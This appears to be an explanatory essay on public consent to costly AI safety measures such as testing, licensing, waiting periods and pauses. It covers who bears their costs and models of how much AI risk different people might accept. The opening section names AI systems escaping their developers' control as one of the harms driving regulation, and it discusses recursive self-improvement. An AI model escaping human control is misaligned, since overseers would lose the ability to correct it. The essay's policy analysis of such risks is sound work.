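# Who pays, who gains and who consents: public support for costly AI safety measures

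## What does it mean for an AI safety measure to have public consent?

An AI safety measure is a law, an agreement or a company rule that restricts, delays or tests advanced AI to reduce the risk of large-scale harm. The harms that drive the debate include AI-assisted cyberattacks and biological weapons, and AI systems that escape their developers' control. Measures range from a duty to report accidents to a halt in development. By the end of 2026, the White House, members of the US Congress and the leading AI companies had all proposed some.

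A rule that prevents a catastrophe protects the people who voted against the rule as well as those who wanted it, but its burdens fall much less evenly. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, is a prominent advocate of slowing down who is unusually frank about what people could lose from delay. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and mentions his father, who died of a disease a few years before doctors could cure it. A patient waiting for such a cure loses something with every month of delay, and an investor in an AI company loses money, but a worker who expects nothing from AI except a lower wage may lose nothing or even gain.

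People also differ in how much they value the social order that a safety measure would preserve. A household with savings, a pension and a government it trusts has more to lose than a household with none of these, though both have lives to lose. So two people can agree on how dangerous AI is and still disagree about a rule to contain it.

### The measures in order of cost

The broadest proposal of late 2026 came from a company. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) set out five principles for legislation on frontier models, the most capable models of the day. The principles touch on most of the kinds of measure below, which are ordered from least to most expensive.

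1. Reporting and outside testing. Developers assess a model's risks, disclose accidents and let outsiders examine their work. Three of Amodei's principles belong here. As Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports, companies would assess risks each time they begin training a frontier model or start using one internally, submit to mandatory testing by agencies or licensed third parties, and give resident evaluators roughly the access that employees have. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" being the administration's term for AI) is a lighter version. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed it on 29 September 2026. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, describes a one-page pact with "four layers of controls and auditing", including outside evaluators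 and independent board oversight.

2. Licensing. Here a government can refuse permission. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reports on a draft from Senate negotiators that pairs this power with a legal duty of care for AI firms and would override state AI laws. Amodei also wants the government to be able to block releases and internal training runs that pose an unacceptable risk, through a defined administrative process. Wilkins (2026), in *Democrats Considering Crackdown That Would Require Government Permission to Train AI Models*, covers a much harsher bill, the Ban Superintelligence Act. Under it a new Department of Artificial Intelligence would issue permits for "advanced" AI, decide what counts as advanced, and have full access to the laboratories' data centres. The worst offenders could face 20 years in prison.

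3. Waiting periods between models. For some weeks a new frontier model may not help to build its successors. The aim is to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve AI systems without human involvement. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Amodei recommended 60 to 90 days, while Anthropic itself adopted 14. Anthropic also put off training its next model by at least six weeks. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, quotes Amodei calling that delay "very substantial", because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

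4. Limits on computing power. Training a frontier model takes a great many specialised chips, so whoever controls the chips can control the training. The limits that Amodei favours point abroad: export controls on chips and chipmaking equipment, and a block on Chinese access to remote data centres. A cap at home would be a different matter, since the country that adopted it would be rationing its own firms and their customers.

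5. A pause. Development of the most advanced systems stops, for a fixed time or until some condition holds. Representative Yassamin Ansari, an Arizona Democrat, wants a pause at the top of the party's agenda, Wilkins reports. Amodei considers stopping or pausing "both infeasible and undesirable", on the grounds that authoritarian states might get there first, that AI's benefits are great and that developers can build it safely.

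The order is rough, because a licensing office that rejected every application would in effect impose a pause, and a 14-day wait may well cost a company less than thorough testing. Some of the costs are also offset. The Straits Times reports that the training delay let Anthropic move staff to security work and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei's fifth principle, moderating how fast capabilities advance across the whole industry, is hard to place on the list because its cost depends almost entirely on the speed legislators choose.

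### What makes a measure legitimate

Legitimacy is a policy's moral right to be imposed, including on those who disagree with it. Perceived legitimacy is people's belief that a policy or an authority has that right. Surveys can measure this belief but can't show whether it is correct, because a majority may sincerely endorse a rule that wrongs a minority, and the public may distrust a rule that is well justified. Philosophers also dispute whether legitimacy requires anyone's actual consent, which is a separate question.

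Much of the vocabulary for judging legitimacy comes from research on the European Union, where decisions reach citizens through long chains of officials. In 1999, the German political scientist Fritz Scharpf distinguished input legitimacy from output legitimacy. In *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, Schmidt and Wood (2019) write that input legitimacy depends on citizens' participation and on how far the government responds to them, while output legitimacy depends on whether the policy works. Schmidt's *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited* added throughput legitimacy, which concerns the process in between: whether officials answer for their decisions, publish their reasons and listen to outside groups.

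Public participation, good results and fair procedure are not fully interchangeable. Scharpf allowed that good results can offset a lack of participation, and that citizens' approval can excuse bad results. Schmidt and Wood explain that fair procedure cannot make up for bad results or for a public with no say, but a bad procedure can cast doubt on both the results and the public's participation.

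AI safety measures cannot easily earn legitimacy through results, because if a waiting period prevents a disaster, the public sees only the wait. Nuclear regulators face a similar difficulty, but they can point to past accidents of the kind they exist to prevent, whereas the worst outcomes that people fear from AI have no precedent. The legitimacy of AI safety measures therefore depends more on the other two sources of legitimacy. Schmidt and Wood regard fair procedure as indispensable where results are indeterminate in the short term and where citizens' influence is distant or diffuse, and both conditions hold for the testing of frontier models.

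The record from late 2026 contains little about the public's say in the decision. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to regulate itself at all. He observes that Anthropic, whose chief executive, Amodei, proposes the pace, is winning the race and preparing to sell shares (it has since done so). Amodei agrees that nobody should treat self-regulation as a complete solution, but the White House accord is self-regulation. President Trump called it "morally binding", and Kanchwala (2026), in *Which Tech Leaders Signed The Voluntary Super Intelligence Accord*, notes that it creates no legally binding rules. All six signatories are companies with a commercial interest in the terms. Schmidt and Wood warn that a process with too many participants of one kind, such as businesses, may do harm even if it counts as inclusive.

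The public can be given more of a say without a referendum. Rose (2026), in *Toward Representative AI Governance*, recommends citizens' assemblies and similar forums, in which the public would set values and priorities and experts would work out the details. Rose cites Taiwan, where former digital minister Audrey Tang says reforms of this kind raised trust from 9% in 2014 to 70% in 2020. This is weak evidence for the method, because Tang helped run the reforms, and in those six years Taiwan also changed its governing party and came through the first year of a pandemic unusually well.

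People also disagree about whether safety reviews should be confidential. ARI's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asks the president to publish the government's voluntary framework for reviewing frontier systems, which supports an executive order of 2 June. The signatories welcome review but object to doing it confidentially. They have a good case, but a published account of how a model failed a test on biological weapons could help someone who wants to build such a weapon. Amodei proposes sending the most sensitive information to independent evaluators or regulators. This would keep it secret, but the public would have to trust the people who hold it.

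### Support for a decision and support for the system

How far people will extend that trust depends on attitudes that are older than any AI policy. In the 1960s and 1970s, the political scientist David Easton distinguished specific support, which is approval of particular decisions and of what the people in office deliver, from diffuse support, which is attachment to the political system itself. Specific support rises and falls with results, while diffuse support changes slowly. People who feel this attachment to the system put up with decisions they dislike, and will pay a tax they hate, because they accept that elections, legislatures and courts have the right to settle the matter.

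A costly safety measure depends more on public trust in institutions than a less costly one does, because people have to give something up before they can see a benefit. People who expect little from present institutions have, almost by definition, little of this trust. A government cannot rely on it when asking them to accept a restriction, and has to win their support for each measure separately.

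Distrust of the current government differs from distrust of the political system as a whole, though the two are easy to confuse in survey data. Rose reports that nearly eight in ten Americans think it urgent for the government to regulate AI, but that there is little agreement on whom to trust with the job. Rose also reports that Democrats and independents have less faith in the federal government than Republicans do, and attributes this gap to Republican control of Washington. If that is right, some of the distrust should shift to Republicans after Democrats take over Congress in January 2027, while distrust of the political system would not change.

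### Four things called support

Strictly speaking, people give consent when asked, and no government has asked its citizens one by one about frontier AI. Commentators usually infer consent from "public support", which can mean at least four things. People may approve of a measure when a pollster describes it. They may care enough about the issue to vote, give money or complain to a representative about it. They may accept a personal loss, such as a higher price, a later treatment or a job that is never created. They may also comply with the rule once it exists.

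People often approve of a safety measure without acting on that approval, or comply with one they oppose. Someone can tell a pollster that a pause is a good idea and never think about it again. An engineer can detest a licensing law and still apply for the licence, out of respect for the law or fear of prison.

A measure needs different kinds of public support at different stages. To get onto the agenda, it needs people who rank the issue high, because politicians have many popular ideas to choose from. Shobita Parthasarathy, a professor of public policy at the University of Michigan, told Stanton that voters in the 2026 midterms sent a message that they are "unhappy about AI", and that Democrats appear to be taking it seriously. To pass, a measure needs approval broad and intense enough to move legislators. In the United States, that can mean enough approval to override a veto, which takes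 two thirds of both chambers. Steven Cohen of Columbia University expects the Trump administration to veto any AI regulation, so a bill would need Republicans who fear their own voters on the subject.

Acceptance of a measure's cost matters most after the measure has passed, when people begin to feel that cost. A poll taken before then is weak evidence of acceptance unless the question named the cost. Compliance also starts to matter once the measure has passed, but it depends mainly on the handful of companies that build frontier models. Amodei argues for binding law on the grounds that "the defection of one company" would be enough to endanger the public. Ordinary people affect compliance mainly when they can get around the rule, for instance by using a less restricted model from abroad.

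Measures later on the list therefore need more consent. Reporting and testing can go ahead with mild approval and the cooperation of a few firms, even if most of the public hardly notices. A company's own waiting period needs only shareholders and customers who tolerate it, not public approval. A pause would need all four kinds of support, and people would have to keep accepting the cost for as long as it lasted.

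### Two rival hypotheses

What, then, should one expect of people who expect little from present institutions?

According to the nothing-to-protect hypothesis, people whom the present order has not treated well will not pay to protect it. To support a safety measure, they would have to pay to preserve that order on the word of officials and executives they distrust. They may approve of the measure in a poll, but they will withdraw their support when they have to pay for it.

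The gains-go-elsewhere hypothesis predicts the reverse, that these people will be the most willing to restrict AI. They expect its profits and conveniences to go to others, so a restriction takes away nothing they were counting on. It also predicts that resistance will come from people who own shares in AI companies, work in the industry or hope AI will help cure them.

The first hypothesis is about what people expect from institutions and the second is about what they expect from AI, and a person can be pessimistic about one and optimistic about the other. Both could also hold for different kinds of support, if low expectations made people more willing to approve a restriction but less willing to pay for it. We therefore can't decide between the hypotheses by comparing groups in opinion polls, particularly when party loyalty also affects the answers.

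Offering these people a share of AI's gains would be a sharper test. If they withhold support for safety measures because they have nothing to protect, a share gives them something to protect, and their support should rise. If they favour restraint because the gains go to others, a share gives them a reason to want AI sooner, and their support should fall unless the offer is conditional on the restriction.

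## Who pays when AI is slowed or restricted, and who gains?

The gains-go-elsewhere hypothesis assumes that people who have gained little from AI lose little when it is restricted. Whether that is true depends on the restriction's incidence, meaning who ends up bearing its costs and receiving its gains, regardless of whom the law charges or pays. Suppose a law makes AI companies pay for outside testing. If a company can raise its prices to cover the fee, its customers pay. If those customers would leave for a cheaper rival abroad, its shareholders pay instead. Economists trace taxes in the same way. For example, drivers end up paying carbon taxes that the law charges to fuel suppliers. Delay has an incidence too, and its losses fall on the people who would have used whatever arrived late.

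### What a slowdown costs and what it buys

Seriously ill people could lose the most from a slowdown. If Amodei is right about how soon AI could cure most major diseases, a delay of a few months would mean that some patients die who would have lived to receive the earlier cure. For each disease, their number is roughly the monthly deaths multiplied by the months of delay. Patients who survive until the later cure would lose some months of health, while those who would have died before even the earlier cure would lose nothing.

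But a delay in AI need not delay a cure by the same amount, because clinical trials take years and a better model speeds up only part of that work. Amodei's proposed waiting period would also still allow the newest model to be used for medical work.

Most of the other costs are financial. Businesses and their customers get better models later. Testing and licensing may make AI services more expensive, especially if the paperwork drives out small developers. A pause might make them cheaper for a while, because chips used for training new models could run existing ones instead. Shareholders lose if slower progress lowers expected profits, though a rule that binds every company also saves them some of the expense of competing to build better models. Fewer new data centres would mean less work for electricians and construction crews, often in places where residents have voted against data centres.

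In return, everyone faces a lower risk of catastrophe, and workers whose jobs AI might take can keep them for longer. A worker who earns $50,000 and could expect only $35,000 in the next job gains $15,000 for each extra year the old job lasts. But employers can keep automating with models already on sale during a pause, so it protects only the jobs that those models can't do.

### Who benefits from AI now

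Under all three measures considered here, people would keep existing models but lose the next improvement. The best available guide to who would have benefited from that improvement is who benefits from AI already.

In American workplaces, the people who gain from AI were mostly doing well before it arrived. In Gallup's *AI Benefits at Work Unevenly Distributed* (Jeffrey Jones, 2026), users report gains in speed and creativity. *The American Job Quality Study* (2026), a Gallup survey of more than 17,000 workers, classes 41% of them as holding "quality jobs", with fair pay, safe conditions, room to advance, a say in decisions and a manageable schedule. That share is 52% among employees who use AI at least weekly and 32% among those who never use it. The 20-point gap does not show that AI improves jobs, because good jobs are often desk jobs, where chatbots are most useful.

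Regular users are also a minority. Chalfant's *Polls show how AI is changing the workplace* (2026) reports that, in the same study, 28% of employees use AI at least weekly and 54% have not used it at work. The U.S. Census Bureau's *About a Third of Workers Who Used AI in the Last Week* (2026) reports wider use, with 55% of workers having used AI on the job. The Bureau asked about 11 specific tasks, such as writing and coding, which may have helped people remember using it.

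The time AI saves is much more concentrated among a few workers than AI use is. For *AI and Time at Work* (2026), Lazer, Uslu and colleagues asked 20,275 American workers how many hours a week AI saves them. A third save at least one hour, but the 9% who save eight hours or more account for over half of all the hours saved. Among workers with a graduate degree, 59% save at least an hour, compared with 20% of high-school graduates. The share is 54% among workers with household incomes above $100,000 and 19% among those below $50,000. The sample came from an online panel rather than a random draw, and people are poor judges of time saved, so the exact hours may be wrong. But the gaps by education and income are large enough that better measurement would probably still show them.

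Workers may not keep the hours AI saves them, since some of that time evidently goes to their employer as extra output. In workplaces where almost everyone uses AI, 66% of workers told Lazer and colleagues that their employer had expected more of them since AI became available, compared with 25% where only a few colleagues use it.

In Groundwork Collaborative's *AI at Work* (2026), 51% of workers expect widespread AI at work to benefit only or mostly business owners and executives, while 6% expect most or all of the benefits to go to workers. One in seven think it will benefit nobody. Groundwork is an advocacy group that has a project called End Corporate Profiteering, and these results support its position. The polling company Ipsos surveyed 1,533 adults in the workforce in June 2026, with a margin of error of 2.7 points.

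Two thirds of these workers expect AI to make work worse in general, and that view varies little by race, gender, education or income. They differ much more about their own jobs:

- By education, 46% of workers with a college degree think AI will help them and improve their job, compared with 19% of those with a high-school education.
- By income, four in ten workers earning over $100,000 expect that improvement. Among those earning under $50,000, more than one in five expect AI to make their job worse and 10% expect AI to replace it, against 5% of high earners.
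- By race, 12% of Black workers and 4% of white workers expect AI to replace their job.

These splits do not cover the question about owners and executives, and figures for the smaller groups are only rough in a sample of this size. But Lazer and colleagues found a similar pattern by seniority. Among workers with limited experience who usually follow instructions, 22% expect AI to have only a negative effect on their job over the next five years, compared with 9% of those who set strategy.

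AI may threaten well-paid workers as well as poor ones. Monroe (2025), in *Workplace exposure to artificial intelligence*, finds that exposure is higher among better-paid workers, depending on how they use AI. Exposure means that AI can do some of a job's tasks, which may help the worker or replace them. An accountant could both gain from AI and need protection from it. Fear of replacement is also spreading. Saad (2026), in *More U.S. Workers Fear Losing Their Jobs to Technology*, reports that 27% of workers worry that technology could make their job obsolete, up seven percentage points in a year.

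Share ownership is more unequal than anything in the workplace. Liverance's *$1 Million in Stocks Puts You Ahead* (2026) reports that the top 10% of Americans own 88% of the stocks that households hold outside retirement accounts. International Business Times' *Wall Street Is Trading Near Record Highs* (2026) reports that the richest 1% own more than half of all stock wealth. The bottom half by wealth held 1.1% of corporate equities and mutual fund shares in early 2026, according to the Federal Reserve's *Share of Corporate Equities and Mutual Fund Shares Held* (2026). If a restriction on AI reduced the value of these holdings by $100, the bottom half would lose about $1.10.

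Many more families own some stock than these figures suggest. *58% of Americans Own Stocks* (Beren, 2026) takes its headline figure from the Federal Reserve's 2022 survey, which counts retirement accounts, but gives the median holding in the bottom half as only $12,600. A family with that much stock would lose $1,260 if the market fell 10%, which is painful but small compared with losing a job.

### Three measures and five groups

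The table shows what each group would probably gain or lose from outside testing, a 90-day wait between models and a multi-year pause, compared with no rule. It omits the lower risk of catastrophe, which every group gets from any measure that works.

| Group | Position now | Outside testing | 90-day wait between models | Multi-year pause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI shareholders | Richest 10% own 88% of household stock outside retirement accounts (measured) | Small loss from fees and later releases (conjectured) | Moderate loss, larger if foreign rivals do not wait (conjectured) | Large loss, mostly to the rich (conjectured) |
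| Professionals who use AI | 59% of workers with a graduate degree save at least an hour a week (measured) | Slightly dearer services, more reliable models (conjectured) | Better tools some months late (conjectured) | Years without better tools, but less risk of replacement (conjectured) |
| Workers exposed to automation | 27% of all workers fear that technology could make their job obsolete (measured) | Almost no effect (conjectured) | A few months' grace (conjectured) | Years to retrain or retire, unless existing models can already do the job (conjectured) |
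| Seriously ill people | Benefit from AI so far unclear (conjectured) | Little effect unless testing holds up medical uses (conjectured) | Some cures late, by no more than the accumulated waits (conjectured) | Possibly fatal delay for some (conjectured) |
| People in poor countries | Few own AI shares (conjectured) | Almost no effect (conjectured) | Cheap medical advice and teaching slightly late (conjectured) | Those services and faster growth years late, but more time to adapt (conjectured) |

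Every effect of a safety measure in the table is conjecture. No government has yet imposed a 90-day wait or a pause on frontier AI, so nobody could measure who lost from one. Researchers have measured only some of the groups' circumstances before any such measure.

Even so, the table gives some support to the gains-go-elsewhere hypothesis. Someone with no shares and no use for AI at work would lose little income from a 90-day wait, and might keep a job a little longer. But poor people also get cancer, and someone who expects nothing from AI at work may still need a drug that AI helps to discover, which workplace surveys don't measure.

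A multi-year pause could also hurt people who own no shares, though a short one would hardly affect them. Stocks made up a record 33% of American household wealth at the end of 2025, according to Axios' *Stocks drive record share of American wealth* (2026), compared with about 27% at the peak of the internet boom in 2000. If a pause ended a rally built on AI, shareholders would spend less, and workers who depend on that spending, such as waiters and builders, would lose income.

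### Why dollars are a poor measure

The obvious way to compare these effects is to convert them all into money. Economists value a reduction in the risk of death by how much people would pay for it. If someone would pay $1,000 to cut their risk of dying by one in 10,000, the implied value of their life is $1,000 divided by 1/10,000, or $10 million. US agencies use about that figure for an average American.

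But willingness to pay depends on ability to pay. Suppose two people want equally to go on living, but one consumes $56,000 a year, the American average in 2023, and the other consumes $14,000. Economists commonly assume that the value of an extra dollar falls with the square of consumption, which makes a dollar matter 16 times as much to the poorer person. If the richer person would pay $1,000 for the one-in-10,000 reduction in the risk of death, the poorer would pay $62.50. Their lives would then be valued at $10 million and $625,000. On the milder assumption that the value of a dollar falls in proportion to consumption, the poorer person would still pay only $250.

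Using one average figure for everyone counts their lives equally, but it creates a problem if everyone also has to pay. If a rule charged both people $1,000 for this reduction, its calculated benefits would equal its costs, but the poorer person would pay $1,000 for something they were willing to pay at most $62.50 for. Charging both the same share of income would still take $250 from the poorer person. None of this means that the poorer person minds dying less, and whether people with less to lose have reason to accept more risk is a separate question.

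The best-known estimate of what AI safety is worth, from Charles Jones's *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (2025), uses an average value of $10 million per life. At that value, avoiding a 1% risk of death would be worth $100,000 per person, more than a year's GDP per head (about $85,000). For comparison, Americans gave up nearly 4% of GDP during the Covid-19 pandemic, when faced with a mortality risk of about 0.3%.

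What people would pay to remove a risk is not yet what they should spend, because the spending may not work. In Jones's model, the best share of GDP to spend, s, satisfies

s / (1 − s) = effectiveness of spending × size of the risk × value of life.

Effectiveness is the percentage by which the risk falls when spending rises by 1%. With deliberately low inputs (an effectiveness of 0.01, a risk of 1% and a life valued at 180 years of consumption), the right-hand side comes to 1.8%, which would justify spending nearly 2% of GDP.

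The full model lets effectiveness change as spending grows. In the baseline, AI carries a 1% risk of extinction, which arrives after ten years. Spending can remove at most half of that risk, and spending a whole year's GDP would remove half of the removable part. The best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for the ten years, which lowers the risk to 0.67%. Jones also ran 10 million simulations with different inputs. The best level of spending averaged 8.1% of GDP and was at least 1% in 65% of the runs. In 33% it was zero, because the risk was very small or spending barely reduced it. These figures ignore future generations. Counting just one, equal in size to the present population, raises the baseline figure from 15.8% to 29.5%.

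Using a different method, Growiec and Prettner (2025) reach a similar result in *The Economics of p(doom)*. They find that even with very low estimates of the danger, a planner acting for society as a whole would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to eliminate it.

Both results make a strong case for spending far more on safety, but neither shows how to divide the cost. Jones models an average American who pays all the costs and receives all the benefits, so the answer is the same whether the money comes from investors or from cleaners. Jones also assumes that AI development goes ahead and asks how much to spend on making it safer. A pause is different because it may postpone cures as well as danger. Jones notes that in earlier work on whether to develop AI at all, fairly large risks could be worth taking if AI reduced mortality.

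Measuring the costs of slowing AI in dollars also distorts them. When Lazer and colleagues count hours, half of the time saved goes to 8% of workers. When they value each hour by household income, 68% of the total goes to the top 10%. A cost estimate that used these values would treat an hour lost by a lawyer as several times worse than an hour lost by a hotel cleaner.

One remedy is to weight each person's dollars by how much a dollar matters to them. The poorer person's $62.50, multiplied by 16, then equals the richer person's $1,000, and their lives count the same. Choosing the weights is a moral judgement, but so is leaving them out, which in effect gives richer people's preferences more influence. Weighting would make the losses of wealthy shareholders in a pause look much smaller, but it would not shrink the losses of the seriously ill, who would lose years of life rather than money.

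## Do people with less to lose have reason to accept more AI risk?

A secure 30-year-old and an 85-year-old with heart failure would both die in an AI catastrophe, but the 30-year-old would lose many more years, and probably better ones. The 85-year-old also has less time to wait for any cure that AI might bring. The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses such differences to argue, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), that the old, the sick and the poor should, other things equal, want advanced AI sooner than comfortable people do. If Bostrom is right, safety measures that involve delay would burden these disadvantaged groups most.

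### Bostrom's argument for haste

Bostrom compares building superintelligence (roughly, AI far more capable than any human) to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. About 170,000 people die every day, and superintelligence might cure diseases and reverse ageing. He counts only the interests of people alive now and leaves future generations for later work.

Bostrom's simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. People alive today have about 40 years left on average without it. He supposes that with superintelligence, medicine could hold everyone's death rate at that of a healthy 20-year-old, which gives a life expectancy of about 1,400 years. Launching then lengthens the average life if (1 − risk of extinction) × 1,400 is more than 40, which holds for any risk below about 97%. This threshold depends heavily on how much life AI would add, and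 Bostrom calculates that if it added only 20 years, the risk would have to be below 33%.

His later models allow for a delay before launch while researchers make AI safer. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the average person does best with a delay of about eight months. If it starts at 50%, the best delay is more than nine years.

Individuals differ widely from the average. People who are old or ill are more likely to die while waiting, and people whose lives are going badly lose less if the gamble fails and gain more if it succeeds. Bostrom then applies prioritarianism, the view that a benefit matters more morally when the person receiving it is worse off. A prioritarian would give $100 to a poor person rather than a rich one even if both would benefit equally. Because the worse off have more to gain from an early launch, giving them extra weight moves the best launch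 date earlier.

Bostrom argues that people in poor countries have fewer years left to live, on average, than people in rich countries, and so have less time to wait. Poor countries' younger populations narrow this gap, he says, but don't close it.

Age is harder to fit into the argument, because an 85-year-old has few years left but has already had more life than most people get. Bostrom rejects the idea that a life is full at about seventy and that later years add little. If that idea were true, the young would count as worse off, since they might never reach seventy, and the best launch date would be significantly later. His evidence against it is a study of hospital patients aged 80 and over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most one month of a remaining year in exchange for excellent health. But this finding also weakens his own case, because patients who value their remaining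 time that highly have more to lose than one would assume from their medical records.

Bostrom's claims are about narrow self-interest, and he warns that people's stated preferences may differ from it. Groups may disagree about how dangerous AI is, an old person may want a slower pace for a grandchild's sake, and some people misjudge their interests or give the answer that sounds respectable. So polls by age and income could not refute him on their own. He also leaves out who would receive AI's gains, which may be the most important question for people who expect little from present institutions.

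### How a person's share changes the gamble

A simple formula, which is an illustration and not Bostrom's model, puts that question back in. Suppose a person has L years left at quality q, where a year in full health and comfort counts as 1. If AI goes well, it can offer a person up to G extra quality-adjusted years, of which this person receives a share s. If it goes badly, they die at once. With a risk of death p, the gamble is worth (1 − p)(qL + sG) years on average, and refusing it is worth qL. The gamble is therefore worth taking when

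p < sG / (qL + sG).

Let G be 60. A secure person with 40 years left at quality 0.9 has 36 quality-adjusted years to lose, while a badly off person with 30 years left at quality 0.5 has 15.

| Person | Share of the gain | Highest risk worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| Secure | 1 | 62.5% |
| Badly off | 1 | 80% |
| Badly off | 0.5 | 67% |
| Badly off | 0.1 | 29% |

If both people receive the full gain, the badly off person should accept more risk than the better-off person, as Bostrom argues. If the badly off person receives only a tenth of the gain, they should accept much less. The two limits are equal when the badly off person's share of the gain, s, is about 0.42 (15/36). Having less to lose is therefore a reason to accept more risk only if the person's potential gain is reduced by a smaller proportion than their potential loss.

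People who expect little from institutions have a low qL under the nothing-to-protect hypothesis and a low s under the gains-go-elsewhere hypothesis. Many people probably have both, and then the formula gives no general answer about whether they have reason to accept more risk.

It does show how strongly a share of AI's gains could affect people's tolerance of risk. Raising the badly off person's share from a tenth to a half raises the highest risk they would accept from 29% to 67%. An unconditional offer of a share might therefore earn their goodwill but weaken their support for a restriction.

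When the risk is lower, the share matters less to the choice between launching now and never launching. If the risk is 10%, the badly off person gains on average from an immediate launch unless their share is below about 3%. That assumes a successful launch leaves nobody worse off. One commenter on Bostrom's paper, cousin_it, fears that powerful people will align AI with themselves and use it to dominate everyone else forever. For anyone who expects that, s is negative and no risk is worth taking.

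Reading these limits as acceptable risks also faces a moral objection. Bostrom notes in a footnote that the risk could stand for the expected fraction of humanity that dies. At the badly off person's limit of 80%, the average is the same if, out of every 100 such people, 80 certainly die so that the other 20 can have 75 good years each instead of 15. Almost everyone would call that monstrous, even if a fair lottery chose the victims. Yet it is arguably better than an 80% chance of extinction, because the survivors could have children.

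A defender can answer that killing people differs from allowing a technology to go ahead, and that the formula describes a person's self-interest, not what a government may do. Bostrom similarly says that his own models imply no particular policy. That defence is fair, but it means that a high limit doesn't entitle anyone to run the risk on other people's behalf.

Prioritarianism itself may favour caution. Bostrom applies it to people's prospects, but a planner can also apply it to how lives turn out, so that a loss to someone who dies early counts for more than an equal gain to someone who lives long. The planner could, for example, value each person's remaining years by their square root, which gives extra weight to short lives. With full shares, the highest acceptable risk would then fall from 80% to 55% for the badly off person and from 62.5% to 39% for the secure one. The badly off person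 would still have more reason to gamble, but the planner should accept less risk for both.

### What waiting costs

Most safety measures would delay AI rather than prevent it, and how much a person stands to lose from a delay depends on how likely they are to die during it. Someone with a 6% chance of dying each year, roughly the rate for Americans in their early eighties, has a 27% chance of dying during a five-year wait. At 0.1% a year, the chance is about 0.5%. Bostrom, citing US life tables, puts the yearly rate for healthy people aged 20 to 25 in rich countries slightly lower, at 0.05–0.08%.

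How much safer would AI have to become to make the wait worthwhile? Suppose that a person cares only about being alive when AI succeeds. If p is the risk of catastrophe today and S is the person's chance of surviving the wait, then the risk has to fall by at least

(1 − p) × (1/S − 1).

For a five-year wait, this gives:

| Risk of catastrophe today | Fall needed at 0.1% yearly mortality | Fall needed at 6% yearly mortality |
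|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.45 points | 33 points (impossible) |
| 20% | 0.4 points | 29 points (impossible) |
| 40% | 0.3 points | 22 points |

The younger person should welcome a five-year pause that makes AI even slightly safer, but at a starting risk of 10% or 20%, the older person would lose from the pause even if it removed all the risk. Their interests differ less over a shorter wait. With the 90-day wait that Amodei proposes and a starting risk of 10%, the risk must fall by about 1.4 percentage points for the older person to benefit and by about 0.02 points for the younger one.

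These figures overstate how much people lose by waiting because they leave out the value of the years lived in the meantime. The error is largest for people who expect only a small share of AI's gains, since the ordinary years ahead are most of what they have.

In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI*, Matthew Barnett (2026) makes the case against delay for the whole population. Barnett, who co-founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work, argues that policy should be based on what AI does for people alive now, because we can predict effects over decades far better than effects over billions of years. He adds that any AI powerful enough to exterminate humanity could also transform medicine. He would accept a one-year delay that cut the risk of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because nearly a billion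 people whom AI might have saved would die in that decade.

The break-even point lies between his two examples. With eight billion people alive, one percentage point of extinction risk amounts to 80 million expected deaths. If AI would prevent all 170,000 deaths a day, delaying it by a year would mean about 62 million more deaths. The delay would then be worth it if it lowered extinction risk by at least 0.8 percentage points. Barnett doubts that a real pause would achieve even that. He thinks the risk is very low, and that planes, lifts and anaesthesia became safer because people used them and fixed what went wrong.

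If Barnett is right about how technologies become safe, that is a reason not to stop AI, but not obviously a reason to speed it up. In a reply to Barnett, the commenter titotal agrees that societies adapt to technology as it spreads, but points out that adapting is harder when change is very fast. Societies also cannot learn from extinction as they can from a passenger plane accident, because nobody would survive it.

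Another reply is that AI's medical benefits would arrive slowly. Charlie Guthmann argues that a shortage of ideas rarely holds up new drugs, and that approval would take at least seven years even if AI could invent a drug instantly. If sufficiently capable AI arrived in 2030, he would not expect large effects on the drugs people take until the early 2040s.

A slow approval process changes who is harmed by a delay in AI, but doesn't by itself reduce the harm, because AI that arrives a year late still produces its cures a year late. A person with a 6% annual risk of death has less than an even chance of surviving 12 years, and the real chance is lower because the risk rises with age. Many people who are now in their eighties or gravely ill would therefore die before the drugs arrived even without the delay, and Bostrom expects them to be the most impatient. More of the loss would fall on people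 now in their sixties and seventies, unless superintelligence shortened the trials or governments relaxed the rules for dying patients.

### Other routes to a cure

The case for haste is also weaker if medicine can advance without superintelligence. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, Yudkowsky and Soares call "now or never" a false choice. They want superintelligence eventually, but think rushing to build it would kill everyone, including the patients it was meant to save. In the meantime, they favor more work on gene therapy, cancer vaccines and AI built for narrow medical tasks. They also recommend preserving the brains of people who die, in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

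Their criticism applies to any comparison between launching now and never launching, including the share formula above. It has less force against Bostrom's timing models, which allow for a later launch. Bostrom also accepts that effective anti-ageing treatments developed without superintelligence could justify a much longer wait. In the formula, such treatments raise qL. If they gave the badly off person ten more good years, the highest risk worth accepting would fall from 80% to 71% with a full share, and from 29% to 19% with a one-tenth share.

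People disagree about whether narrow medical AI can deliver those years. Barnett expects general-purpose AI agents to do far more for health than specialised tools such as AlphaFold, which predicts protein structures. He argues that medicine relies on the rest of the economy. For example, more medical research in 1925 would not have produced widespread MRI machines, which also needed an industry to liquefy helium. On this view, AI's generality makes it both dangerous and useful. Brain preservation is an even weaker substitute for most patients. Bostrom thinks existing methods have a decent chance of working, but notes that hardly anyone signs up.

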